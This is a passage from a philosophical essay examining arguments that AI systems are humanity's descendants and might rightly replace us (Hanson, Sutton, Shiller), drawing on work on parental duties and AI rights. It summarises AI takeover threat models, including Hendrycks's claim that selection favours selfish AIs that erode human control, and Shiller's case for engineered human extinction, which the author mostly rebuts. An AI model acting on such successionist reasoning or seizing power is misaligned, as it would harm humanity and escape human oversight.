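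Genetic and cultural inheritance can also diverge without any machines. A celibate priest may pass on a great deal of culture and no genes, while a farmer with nine children may do the reverse. Tyler attributes the fall in birth rates in most Western countries to competition between the two, since people who spend their time learning and spreading ideas have less time for babies. Whether or not he is right about birth rates, "favour your descendants" could mean favouring those who inherit our genes or those who inherit our culture.

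Tyler could have made the simpler point that human children are our descendants too. They inherit our genes and most of our culture, so by any measure they have at least as good a claim as the machines. Hanson describes a conflict between the present generation and future ones, but replacement would also create a conflict between our human and machine descendants, and the human ones would disappear. A rule to favour our descendants would hardly require us to let that happen.

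Having descendants also doesn't guarantee that a group survives. When Patel worried about future generations, Sutton asked whether he had in mind something like the Neanderthals giving rise to *Homo sapiens*. Neanderthals were more our cousins than our ancestors, but they interbred with modern humans, and many people today carry a little of their DNA. Neanderthals are therefore extinct even though they have living biological descendants.

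### What do the machines inherit?

Hanson's list of what machines will get from us is largely a forecast, and his essay cites no study of whether AI systems value anything on the list. Developers train a large language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further by rewarding the answers they prefer. The model picks up languages, facts, jokes, ways of arguing and prejudices, but people dispute whether it also comes to care about anything.

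In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation about this between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. In Lantz's version, Hanson claims that ChatGPT cares about Star Trek versus Star Wars because we made it care, and Grace replies that it can pretend to care, briefly. Hanson expects later systems to have real values and to feel our old quarrels vividly, partly because an AI will sell better if it acts as though it had our values. He adds that we raise children the same way, pressuring them to act as if they shared our values until eventually they do.

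The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs will have values like ours because developers will train them to fit into the human economy. That seems right. Pressure works on a child partly because she already has a human brain, with a need for affection and a capacity for shame. The same pressure on a very different sort of mind might produce only good manners, as a waiter can be charming to customers he dislikes.

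The inheritance could also be unwelcome. Human culture includes fraud, slavery and wars of conquest, and a machine that picked up the worst of it would still be our descendant in Hanson's sense.

Even if the first machines loved what we love, Hanson's theory gives little reason to expect that later ones would. In the blog post *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argued that we should expect evolved descendants, whether biological or artificial, to come to value having more descendants. If mobs punish them for breaking norms, selection will favour those who please mobs, but only as a means of leaving more descendants. Music and friendship would presumably last only as long as they served that end. Hanson is fairly hopeful that many such things will serve it. In *Future Generations*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he points out that everything we treasure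 in human nature arose under competition. But he admits that war and torture did too, and he mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that competition might one day eliminate consciousness.

Dan Hendrycks (2024), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the same theory and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. He argues that selection will decide which AIs become most influential, that it favours selfish agents, and that advanced AIs will therefore favour themselves and their kin while human control erodes. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, question how far natural selection can explain the development of AI. Developers choose which systems to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed, and breeders have produced dogs that are devoted to people. But if developers' choices matter more than blind selection, neither Hendrycks nor Hanson can rely on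 general truths about evolution.

### Does it matter what selection favours?

Even if AI systems are our descendants, and selection favours creatures who side with their descendants, it doesn't follow that we ought to side with them. Selection favours a trait only in the sense that the trait spreads. Some fertility doctors have wronged their patients by secretly using their own sperm, but they fathered dozens of children and so did extremely well by the standard of selection. A couple who use contraception and never have children do badly by that standard and have done nothing wrong.

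On a more charitable reading, Hanson only wants to explain away a fear. Our alarm at strange minds evolved to deal with rivals, so perhaps we shouldn't trust it when the strange minds are our own descendants. This might persuade someone whose only objection is instinctive unease about machine minds. But our fondness for descendants also evolved. If an evolutionary origin discredits the fear, it discredits the fondness too, and we have to ask what the machines would actually be like.

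The fondness that evolved between parents and offspring also tends to be one-sided. Selection far more reliably favors parents who look after their young than young who look after parents who can have no more offspring. If we let this fondness guide us, we would make sacrifices for machines that had no similar reason to make any for us.

Hanson has treated the matter as partly a choice. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, quotes him asking which of the influences that shaped you do you now embrace, and which do you reject as random errors. You might endorse every accident that shaped you or, at the other extreme, see yourself as a player in the game of natural selection and reject everything about yourself that won't help your descendants win. Few people would go that far, because they would have to count their love for a childless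 friend as a mistake.

### Whose descendants?

Whether AI systems are "our descendants" depends on who "we" are as well as on what counts as a descendant. Conquerors have often raised families on land whose owners they had killed. Their children were descended from humans, but not from the victims, who would have found no comfort in knowing that humanity would go on. If a few companies build the machines that take over the world, everyone else may reasonably feel the same way.

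If descent is cultural, as in Hanson's account, a language model's ancestry is in one respect much more widely shared than any human being's, because it learns from millions of writers, whereas a child has two parents. This is probably the best argument for the idea that AI belongs to all of us. But people contribute very unequally. Those whose languages have few books and web pages contribute hardly anything, while developers decide which behaviour to reward.

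*Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* predicts that current methods will give AIs a somewhat arbitrary mixture of the values that are easiest to implement and the values of the most influential developers. To the extent that AIs get their values because those are easy to implement, the author refuses to call them descendants. To the extent that AIs copy influential people's culture, the author somewhat approves, because like-minded people are reproducing, but is also somewhat concerned that the offspring will have too much of other people's values. The author also complains that Hanson and his opponents both talk as if AIs must be either entirely our descendants or not at all.

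If descent comes in degrees, it also varies from person to person. The same AI system might be fairly closely related to an engineer in California and only very distantly related to a herder in Mongolia. Any loyalty based on descent would vary in the same way, so the herder would have little reason to think she was betraying her own descendants by resisting the system.

### The charge of "othering"

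Hanson suspects that people disagree about AI mainly because some treat the machines as outsiders and others do not. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes our willingness to "'other' AIs" partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change. He had explained this more fully in a short commentary, later reprinted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. He argued there that because change is speeding up, people increasingly live to see younger generations become more powerful than they are and adopt values they dislike, and that it matters little whether those generations are machines or biological. He called people who want central control over the values of the future "value totalitarians".

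A reply in the same post objects that someone could also call a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design our child, but nobody would conclude that we should treat it as a child. Hanson needs to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the ways that matter.

Carlsmith sets out the charge of othering as an argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. According to Hanson, these people are wrong about all of this, so their extra fear is just arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

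Carlsmith replies that everything depends on whether they are wrong. He imagines Bob, who, unlike us, likes to murder people. If Bob is about to gain a lot of power, it is fine to hold your babies close, and often fine to try to control him. Tolerance does not mean putting up with whatever anyone does. Carlsmith also denies that the people most afraid of AI are prejudiced against silicon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone but is generally happy to care about the welfare of machines that can feel. Hanson expects laws and social incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith doubts that these would still protect us if AIs held most of the hard power.

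Hanson's case also depends on future humans being stranger than we imagine. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he thinks this was mostly due to competition, chance and new circumstances, and very little to reasoning. If we accept that our human descendants' values will drift from ours in the same way, it may seem arbitrary to object when machines' values do.

Carlsmith thinks this should make us more worried about future humans, and no less worried about machines. We are glad the Greeks didn't fix our values in advance, but almost any being is glad to have its own values. Creatures who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered with theirs. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad. Perhaps we could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his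 own standards. Hanson can't take much comfort from this, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change. Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later people value, and thinks that those who want to control the values of AIs should feel it too.

Hanson noticed a similar asymmetry when he talked to Callard. Suppose a transporter destroys your body and builds an exact copy on another planet. He says people are split about evenly on whether the copy will be them, but when they imagine having just stepped out of the machine, they are all sure they were the person who stepped in. Successors might look back on us as their ancestors with the same confidence, but that wouldn't oblige us to see ourselves in them.

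Part of Hanson's complaint seems fair. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that stories about AI takeover often assume that AIs will act as a bloc. Clever people could unite against everybody else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AIs might also divide along other lines, with humans and machines on both sides, and then "us" and "them" would no longer mean humans and machines. Another commenter doubts that this would help us much unless the AIs reliably shared our aims. The European empires often fought one another, but this did little good to the people they ruled.

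Patel's remark to Sutton that the Nazis were human too applies even if machines are family. Patel added that calling AIs kin doesn't address the worry that beings we don't fully understand would gain so much power so quickly. Hanson accepts that kinship has limits, and told Callard that parents might reject children who became Nazis. He also told Callard that many readers of his book *The Age of Em*, about a future society of emulated human minds, refused to accept those minds as their descendants. He considers it an open question how far descendants can depart from our values before we disown them. But if our loyalty depends on what they are like, their descent from us can't settle whether we should let them replace us.

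In a second conversation, Minds Almost Meeting's *Partiality*, Callard distinguishes two reasons for siding with humans against AI. Some people do it simply because humans are their own group, and others because they think humans have a special value. Hanson says that most of the people he talks to do it for the first reason. The argument from descent addresses these people, since it would count AI systems as part of their group. People who side with humans for the second reason will want to know whether machines would have any of what is valuable in human life. Hanson expects machines to have some kind of love and laughter, and isn't sure why he should mind if it isn't the current human kind.

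### Could machines carry on what we are doing?

Some people may care less about their line of descent than about whether anyone will carry on what they have worked for. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argued in his two Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, that this matters to us far more than we realise. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler, who doesn't believe in a life after death, uses "afterlife" to mean the ordinary lives of other members of our species after we have died.

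Scheffler imagines that the Earth will end thirty days after your death, or that humans have become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Neither event would shorten your life, but he conjectures that many things would then matter less to us, and that we would be "less convinced of their value or worth" (quoted in Cholbi 2015). Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* lists scientific research, political activism, protecting the environment and having children among the activities at risk, and possibly also art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex.

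Hanson thinks this goes too far. He compares the last generation to colonists on Mars who see an asteroid hit the Earth and realise that 99% of humanity is gone. They would be very sad, but he doubts that they would lie on the couch or start killing one another. Callard worries that if each generation's life gets its meaning from the next, the arrangement looks like a pyramid scheme, because humanity won't last for ever. These are good reasons to doubt that everything we do depends on those who come after us. Some of it surely does, though, since few people would plant an oak wood if they expected nobody to be alive when it matured.

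The infertility scenario resembles the gentlest form of replacement, except that in replacement machines remain after us. Scheffler's conjecture concerns other human beings, so whether machines could fill the same role is a separate question.

This probably varies with the project. A doctor looking for a cure for childhood leukaemia wants children to get better, so if machines finished her research after the last child had grown up, they would achieve nothing she cared about. A physicist who wants someone to find out what dark matter is could be content for a machine to do it, provided the machine understood the answer. Traditions fall somewhere in between. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises Scheffler's view that people who take part in a tradition can think of themselves as "custodians" of its values for the future. A custodian hopes to hand the tradition on to somebody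 who will look after it because it is worth looking after. Machines might qualify if they played Schubert because they loved the music, but not if they kept every recording in perfect condition and never listened to one.

Machines could therefore descend from us and still fail to carry on anything we care about. Descent doesn't seem necessary for that either. When Callard asked Hanson how reassuring he would find it if humanity died out but an alien civilisation lived on, he said it would reassure him because there would still be creatures who found their lives valuable. He compared himself to an islander who watches lava coming down the hill and remembers that people from another island once visited. The islander will lose his culture, family and friends, which is terribly sad, but at least somebody will go on. The islander would still have every reason to divert the lava if he could. Hanson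 said he does have some allegiance to humanity over the aliens, though he isn't sure how strong it is.

Those aliens need not have heard of us. Aliens who had learned to love our music from our broadcasts would be even more reassuring, and on Hanson's definition they would be partly our descendants, because our culture would have caused something similar in them. This undermines his contrast between aliens and descendants. If descent can run through culture, aliens can become partly our descendants by learning from us, and machines that we build may be our descendants only to a very small degree.

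## How far does the comparison with parents and children hold?

Descent in Hanson's sense means only that one thing produces others like it, but parenthood also brings duties. Parents owe their child things that they don't owe the child next door. People who build AI systems might likewise owe those systems more than they would owe a stranger, because they made them, however little of our culture the systems carry on. Nobody on Earth would have this kind of duty, a creator's obligation, to Williams's aliens. If the duty went far enough, it might even require us to make way for our creations, and then having made them would weaken the case for resisting them.

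### What makers owe

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that we would owe some AI systems more than we owe human strangers. They mean human-grade AI, which would reason much as people do and have a similar capacity for joy and suffering. They start from the principle that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if some relevant difference between them justifies it. They count only a being's psychology and social relationships as relevant, so what it is made of matters only if it affects those. They think some possible AIs would not differ from us in any relevant respect and would therefore deserve about as much consideration as we do.

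So far the AI has the standing of a human stranger. Its makers owe it more because they are responsible for its existence and for much of its character. They might be able to set its usual level of happiness, for instance, or make it more or less likely to find friends and worthwhile work. If it turns out miserable, they are to blame in a way they aren't for a stranger's misery. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that anyone who deliberately creates such an AI must support it, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. They say the same of people who buy and launch one, or adopt one, and they think a whole society can share the responsibility if its policies harm its AIs.

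The opposite view, which can be tempting, is that the AI owes its makers everything and they owe it nothing. Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate this idea of existential debt with a robot. You build a human-grade robot for $1,000, and it costs $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, you decide you would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. The robot protests that its life is worth as much as yours. You reply that it is ungrateful, that it would never have had those two years without you, and that how you spend your money is up to you.

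This reply resembles a defence of eating humanely raised meat. A steer has a happy life and would never have existed if the rancher hadn't meant to slaughter it, so perhaps its life and death, taken together, do it no wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza aren't sure whether this defence works for cattle. To show that it fails for beings like us, they describe Ana and Vijay, who have a son and give him eight happy years. On his ninth birthday, they decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. They can't easily find anyone else to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. They argue that he has nothing to resent, because they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen.

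Ana and Vijay can say everything the robot's owner said, but what they did is still monstrous. The boy in some sense owes them his existence, but Schwitzgebel and Garza deny that this is "a callable debt". We wouldn't think better of Ana and Vijay if they lived somewhere without laws or customs making parents responsible for their children, so the lack of such a custom for robots doesn't undermine the comparison.

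If giving someone existence doesn't entitle the creator to demand something in return, then having made human-grade AIs doesn't entitle people to enslave them, switch them off at will or expect their obedience. Grown children may owe their parents something, but more plausibly for years of care than for conceiving them, so machines neglected by their makers might owe them very little. Ana and Vijay's case also counts against machines that would get rid of us. Moravec expected a takeover to be swift and painless, but Ana and Vijay wronged their son even though he had a good life and a painless death.

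How much a maker owes an AI depends on their relationship, and Schwitzgebel and Garza offer three partial models. An employer's duties are usually too weak, but they might fit an AI that could manage on its own and took the job willingly. A parent's duties fit best when the AI couldn't survive without its maker's support and the maker helps shape its character as it grows. Even then, the match is imperfect if the AI has mature judgement from the start. A god's duties fit an AI whose maker has profound control over its mind and surroundings. Their example is a version of the computer game *The Sims* in which the characters are conscious. The player could adjust their personalities, send disasters, bring back the dead and undo the past by reloading a saved game, and would probably have a god's duty not to let them suffer needlessly.

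Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, extend the idea to artificial life, including simulated organisms and robots made from living cells, and add the pet owner to the list of models. They argue that responsibility for a child's existence can't fully explain a parent's duties, since adoptive parents have duties too. Children and artificial beings are also vulnerable without having agreed to be. Friends, lovers and employees mostly have some say in whether to depend on somebody, but a simulated person is in its maker's power from the beginning.

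This explanation fits the $10 robot much better than it fits the beings in Moravec's forecasts. A system that could take over the world would no longer be at anyone's mercy. Its makers might still be responsible for the character they gave it, but any duty that came from its dependence would have ended by the time it was strong enough to replace them, and humans would then be the vulnerable ones.

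### Care, a fair start and an inheritance

Parents may owe their children care for as long as they need it, a fair start in life and perhaps an inheritance. Whether any of these duties could require a parent to give up her place is a separate question.

Care can require a parent to give up sleep, money and ambitions, and most of us would expect her to run into a burning house for a toddler. But she takes that risk because of an emergency, and she would normally do the child more good by staying alive. A mother who killed herself to give her healthy daughter a bigger bedroom would badly misunderstand what care requires. If a human-grade AI needed electricity, repairs and company, its makers would have to provide them, which might take considerable money and effort. It is hard to think of a need that only their disappearance could meet, unless they had designed the AI to have one.

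That exception matters because makers have some control over what their creations need. Suppose a company could build minds that would be miserable unless they had the whole planet to themselves. They would have a serious complaint against the company for giving them needs it had no right to satisfy. Schwitzgebel and Garza think makers have a duty not to give an AI features that doom it to pointless misery. The obvious way for the company to fulfil that duty is to build minds with more modest needs, or to build no minds at all.

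A fair start involves more than staying alive. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that human-grade AI should have self-respect and be free to explore values other than those we might impose. They worry especially about servants designed to sacrifice themselves cheerfully. Their argument counts against Moravec's plan to keep superior minds in bondage by building robots that enjoy it. It also rules out building machines that could never want anything for themselves, which would be an easy way to avoid replacement.

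But someone who is free to explore values isn't free to act on all of them at other people's expense. Parents who let their son question everything they taught him have not agreed to let him burn down their house. Whether a start is fair also depends partly on what others starting out are given. A school that gave one pupil all the teachers and sent the rest home would be giving her an enormous advantage rather than a fair start.

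Inheritance looks more promising for the successionist, because heirs do take over what their parents had, but an heir ordinarily waits until the parents die, and the parents may spend much of the money first. French law reserves part of an estate for the children, but they share it equally, and none of them can demand it while the parent is alive. Parents who left everything to a brilliant youngest child and turned the others out of the house would wrong the others, even if the youngest made better use of the money. If our successors replaced us, human children would lose their share, like the older siblings, and would also lose any children they might have had.

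Makers would owe their AIs more than they owe strangers, but this doesn't strengthen the case for letting AIs replace us. Makers also owe more to their human children than to strangers, so the two duties would compete. And a special duty to one person doesn't entitle anybody to take what belongs to another. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education when a stranger's child needs the money more, but he may not steal the stranger's savings. O'Brien (2022) points out in *Children, Partiality, and Equality* that common sense gives parents latitude to favour their own children, which is already hard to reconcile with the impartial concern for others that justice seems to require. Giving one's own creations the whole planet must be much harder to reconcile with justice than paying for a child's private tuition.

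Schwitzgebel and Garza begin their 2015 article with a passage from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* in which the creature tells his maker, Victor, that he is due Victor's justice and affection above all others. Later in the novel he asks for a companion and promises that they will live in the wilds of South America, away from people. He is asking for something like care and a fair start. Victor agrees but then destroys the half-finished companion, because he fears that the pair's children might one day threaten the human race. A reader can think that Victor treated his creature abominably and still doubt that he was entitled to risk everyone else's future to make amends.

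### Causing, rearing and a shared life

Parents also favour their children beyond what duty demands, and most of us think they have good reason to. If people had similar reasons to favour AI systems, those reasons might decide the question in the machines' favour. Whether people have such reasons depends on where a parent's reasons come from. In most families, the people who caused a child to exist also bring her up and have a close relationship with her, so it is hard to tell which of these gives them reason to favour her. With AI systems, different people may fill these roles, or nobody may.

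*What Is The Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?* (2025) argues that causing a child to exist is enough to give parents enforceable duties, because it puts the child in peril. A baby can't feed itself, so the people who put it in that position have to get it out, much as someone who knocks a stranger into a river has to pull him out. The makers of a helpless AI would have the same duty. But the duty ends when the danger does, so it gives no one a reason to make sacrifices for an AI that is in no danger. If the makers have put other people in danger, the same reasoning gives them a duty to those people.

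Causal accounts also have trouble identifying the parents. *A lost cause?*, a critique of such accounts, sets out three criteria that any plausible version must meet and argues that all causal accounts face fundamental problems. One familiar difficulty is that many people help to cause a birth, who can include the grandparents, a fertility doctor and the friend who introduced the couple. Far more people help to cause a large language model, from the makers of its chips to everyone whose writing was used to train it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* contrasts genetic accounts of parenthood, on which biology determines who the parents are, with intentional accounts, on which biology matters less. An AI presumably has no parents on a genetic account, but on an intentional account its parents are the people who set out to make it, which excludes a novelist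 whose books it was trained on.

Rearing makes better sense of adoption. A couple who adopt a baby and bring her up are her parents in the ways that matter most to her, though they played no part in her conception. Developers do something a little like rearing when they reward some of a model's answers and discourage others. But much of this work is automatic, whereas parents get to know a child as they raise her. It is also unclear how many children the developers would have raised, since a company can train one model and then run thousands of copies. Even if training counts as rearing, it gives special reasons only to the people who did the training.

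The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that many of our special reasons come from a shared history. As Nina Brewer-Davis explains in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, he compares two travellers. Many different people help the first along the road. He owes each of them thanks, and once he has returned the favour he moves on. The second gets the same help from a single companion, and he gains an open-ended reason to care about that companion. Kolodny's principle is that we should respond to a shared history much as we should respond to its separate encounters, but in a way that also reflects the importance of having shared them all with one person. Brewer-Davis complains that he doesn't explain why sharing them with one person is important. Her own explanation is that people who spend time together influence each other's minds, and that this mutual influence gives them special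 reasons.

A person who talked to the same AI system every day might come to share a history of this kind with it, if it remembered her and each influenced the other. But a system that talks to millions of people may hardly change in response to any one of them. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, finds a further obstacle in Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which a man, Theodore, and an operating system, Samantha, fall in love. Samantha eventually admits that she is in love with hundreds of other people and is talking to thousands of other operating systems at the same time. She can't make Theodore understand that this doesn't lessen her love for him. McKeown attributes this failure to differences in their bodies as well as their minds. He also warns against assuming that a being lacks morally relevant characteristics because we can't understand its preferences. Samantha might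 deserve as much consideration as Theodore, even though their relationship didn't last.

Where people and AI systems do share a history, what it gives them reason to do depends on what the history was like. Kolodny denies that the victim of an abusive relationship has any reason to keep submitting to it. He also denies that shared history gives reasons for loyalty within groups such as pirates, who come together to harm outsiders. Brewer-Davis is less sure about the pirates. One may have nursed another through scurvy, and the other may have whittled him a peg-leg, so perhaps they do have reason to be loyal to each other. This seems right, and an AI company's engineers and its machine might likewise have good reason to be devoted to each other. But their devotion would give outsiders no reason to give way to the machine, just as the pirates' loyalty gives the merchants they rob no reason to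 hand over their cargo.

The comparison also has a problem of timing, because the AI systems that might replace us mostly don't exist yet, so nobody has reared them or shared anything with them. Douglas (2019), in *Parental Partiality and Future Children*, asks whether parents may favour a child they have yet to conceive. In one example, a couple win £10,000 and set it aside for their future child's education instead of giving it to a charity that educates poor children in Africa. Common sense seems to allow this, but Douglas argues that the usual justifications for parental partiality are weaker before conception. The couple have no agreement with the child and haven't begun to create her. They also can't love her as a particular person, because they don't know which person she will be. In another example, a phone call makes a man fifteen minutes late delivering a sperm sample to a fertility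 clinic, so a different sperm fertilises the egg. He and his partner will have a different child as a result, but it is doubtful that they would feel any loss.

Developers can abandon one design for another in much the same way, so our reasons to be partial to machine successors are weakest while we can still decide whether to build them. But in the gentlest kind of replacement, the human children who lose out don't exist yet either. Douglas's argument therefore weakens our reasons to favour them too, and supports partiality only towards children who already exist.

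Another justification for partiality is the value of love. Douglas quotes the philosopher John Cottingham, who argues that if we assessed our children's needs as an impartial observer would, we would lose the special concern that makes up love. People may one day love machines, and the same argument would then justify favouring the machines they love. But that love would end if either the people or the machines disappeared, so its value is a reason to live with the machines rather than make way for them.

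Love also makes people unwilling to accept substitutes. Douglas imagines a mother who is very affectionate toward her child but wouldn't mind if another child took his place. We would hardly say that she loved him. Similarly, someone who would be content to see humanity replaced by something better may care a great deal about intelligence or happiness, but she probably doesn't love human beings. So parental love is an awkward attitude for a successionist to appeal to.

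### Where the comparison breaks

Moravec likened our replacement to the passing of a generation, but parents die whether or not their children replace them. A woman who inherits the family farm hasn't shortened her father's life, and he would have had to leave the farm to someone. Moravec's defenders can reply that everyone now alive will die anyway too, and that the gentlest kind of replacement would shorten nobody's life. This is a good answer to the charge of killing, but it doesn't show that the end of humanity is like the end of a generation, because a species, unlike a generation, can go on for as long as its members have children. The reply also depends on people continuing to die of old age. Machines clever enough to replace us might be clever enough to prevent that, and then even individual parents would have to choose whether to make way for their successors.

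Children do not usually remove their parents. The Mughal prince Aurangzeb imprisoned his father, Shah Jahan, and took his throne, but people don't regard this as how families should behave. The young often take over their elders' jobs and firms, sometimes before the elders want to go, but people who retire normally keep their homes, savings and votes. They can count on this partly because their children love them, and partly because the young expect to be old one day and want the rules that protect old people to last. Machines that don't age would have no such interest in keeping those rules, and they might not love the people they replace.

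Our successors might have moral motives instead. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI systems could have the kind of rational and moral agency that gives them duties, as well as interests that give them rights. If so, they would presumably have a duty not to kill us or take what we need to live, just as our children do. If they were as good as Williams's aliens are supposed to be, they would take that duty seriously. The comparison with families would then imply that they have a reason to look after us, which is not the conclusion successionists usually use it to support.

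Human generations also overlap, with parents and children living alongside each other for decades, arguing about how to live, and changing each other's minds. The defender can say that people and machines would overlap too, perhaps for centuries, and that the change might be so gradual that nobody could say when it happened. A slow change would certainly be better than a sudden one, because it would leave time to correct mistakes. But human generations keep overlapping, because when today's children are grandparents, they will live alongside new children. If machines replace us, the overlap will end when there are no more humans.

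Machine successors would displace a whole population, whereas a newborn baby takes up one place in the world and most people never notice. Human generations also displace whole populations, since hardly anyone alive in 1900 is alive now. But the people who took their places were the children of families all over the world, and most families would have no part in raising successors that came from a few laboratories.

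Parents know roughly what kind of being they will have. They can't tell whether a baby will be shy or good at maths, but they don't seriously wonder whether she will be able to feel anything. Whether AI systems can feel anything may remain in dispute for a long time. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, warns that we might soon build systems whose personhood is debatable and have to decide whether to give them full rights. If we give them full rights, we may sacrifice people for things that have no interests. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a fire in which five humans die so that six robots can be saved, and the robots turn out to have no experiences. If we withhold those rights, we may enslave or kill beings who matter as much as we do. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that we avoid building such systems.

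A defender could answer that doubt about whether machines feel anything is no excuse for neglecting them, just as it would be wrong to starve an animal because we weren't certain that it felt hunger. This is a reason to treat such machines carefully, but a poor reason to leave them the planet, because if they felt nothing, only animals would be left to enjoy it.

Finally, the machines may turn out very differently from what their makers intended. A defender of Sutton's outlook can reply that we guide children without controlling them, which is roughly the point on which Sutton and Patel came closest to agreeing. Anyone who demanded a guarantee that her child would never do harm could not have children. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument for letting AIs explore their own values also supports this attitude.

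Parents can let go of their children because they don't have to rely on guidance alone. A baby is born with human feelings that her parents didn't have to design. For years she is too weak to do much damage, and her parents control much of what she does. By the time she could do serious harm, they have some idea of what she is like. If she becomes a violent adult, the police and the courts can usually deal with her. Someone who builds a machine more powerful than any human institution can't count on these safeguards.

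Makers may also start with more control than any parent has, because they can influence what the machine will want. In this they are more like the player in Schwitzgebel and Garza's version of *The Sims* than like parents. Parents can often say truthfully that they didn't cause their son's cruelty, but a company would find that much harder to say if it had trained a machine to want the wrong things, even by accident.

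## Do we have a duty to create better successors and make room for them?

Makers may have duties to a machine once it exists and can suffer, but until then there is nobody for them to neglect. If a laboratory draws up plans for a thousand contented machines and never builds them, no machine has lost anything. Williams's aliens, by contrast, exist before we meet them. If they come here because their own planet is dying and we turn them away, they will die, and they have a reasonable complaint about how we treated them.

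So anyone who wants us to make room for AI successors can't just appeal to the successors' interests. She has to show that we have a reason to create them, and that we should create them instead of human children, not just alongside them.

### Can we wrong someone by not creating them?

Most of us don't think that a couple who stop at three children have wronged the happy fourth child they could have had. David Benatar holds that we can't harm anyone by failing to create them, because if nobody exists, nobody misses out on the good things in life. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Jon Rueda (2022) contrasts this view with that of R. M. Hare, who thought that classical utilitarians, concerned with total happiness, should take account of possible people's interest in existing. Utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences can disagree with Hare,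 since beings who don't exist have no preferences yet.

Hare's view is hard to accept if it means that we harm possible people by not creating them. There is no limit to the number of happy beings we might create, so each of us would be harming a vast number of them whenever we did anything else. But a utilitarian can say, without appealing to harm, that a happy life is good and that we have some reason to add good things to the world, even if nobody could complain if we didn't.

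We also seem to have duties about the future that we could breach without making anyone worse off. Suppose we use up the Earth's resources. Our way of life will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive will be ones who would never have existed if we had been more careful. If their lives are worth living, we won't have made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think it would be wrong to use up the resources, so the lack of a victim doesn't show that the choice is permissible.

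### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller uses this thought in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) to argue that we should replace ourselves. He assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, write novels and enjoy the beauty of a theorem. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as bodies that ache and decay, desires that can't be satisfied, and cruelty to outsiders. Evolution gave us traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made anyone happy, and engineers don't have to copy them.

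Shiller then introduces his Future Beneficence Principle, that we ought to make later generations much better off whenever we would have to give up relatively little, even if this changes who will exist. He defends it by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle, which forbids us to benefit ourselves when this would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Someone might accept that principle but reject Shiller's because they think doing harm is worse than allowing people to have worse lives, but Shiller finds this distinction highly suspect.

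Someone might instead say that we mustn't lower people's well-being but needn't raise it. Shiller answers that when our choices determine who will exist, we can't lower or raise any particular future person's well-being. We can only choose between a better-off group and a different, worse-off one. If we have a duty not to choose the worse-off group, he thinks we should expect an equal duty to choose the better-off one. He adds that most policies with effects far in the future will do some good and some harm, so if the good counted for nothing, we could hardly adopt any of them.

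Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence is that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life, or at least as good a life as the others. He had in mind medical choices in ordinary human reproduction, but Shiller extends the idea to machines. Shiller argues that if an artificial child would have a better life than a biological one, we should choose the artificial child, and that being made of silicon rather than born from a human body makes no moral difference.

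Shiller argues against having both kinds of children because resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep a human being alive could do more good if we used them for machines. He concludes that once we can design creatures that live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote the resources to them.

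Shiller's proposal is gentler than this sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last. The final humans would have each other and their artificial offspring for company. He wouldn't stop anyone from having natural children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a strict duty or just the good and decent thing for our species to do. In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to the machines. This is consistent with his argument, since animals don't produce much well-being for the space they take up. Many readers will take it as a sign that the argument has gone wrong, and Shiller allows that people may read the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

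### From choosing a child to ending the line

Rueda points out that procreative beneficence applies only to people who are going to have a child anyway. He thinks humanity as a whole meets this condition, because most people want humanity to go on having descendants. But the descendants they want are nearly always human. It is odd to use their wish to continue the human line as an argument for ending that line.

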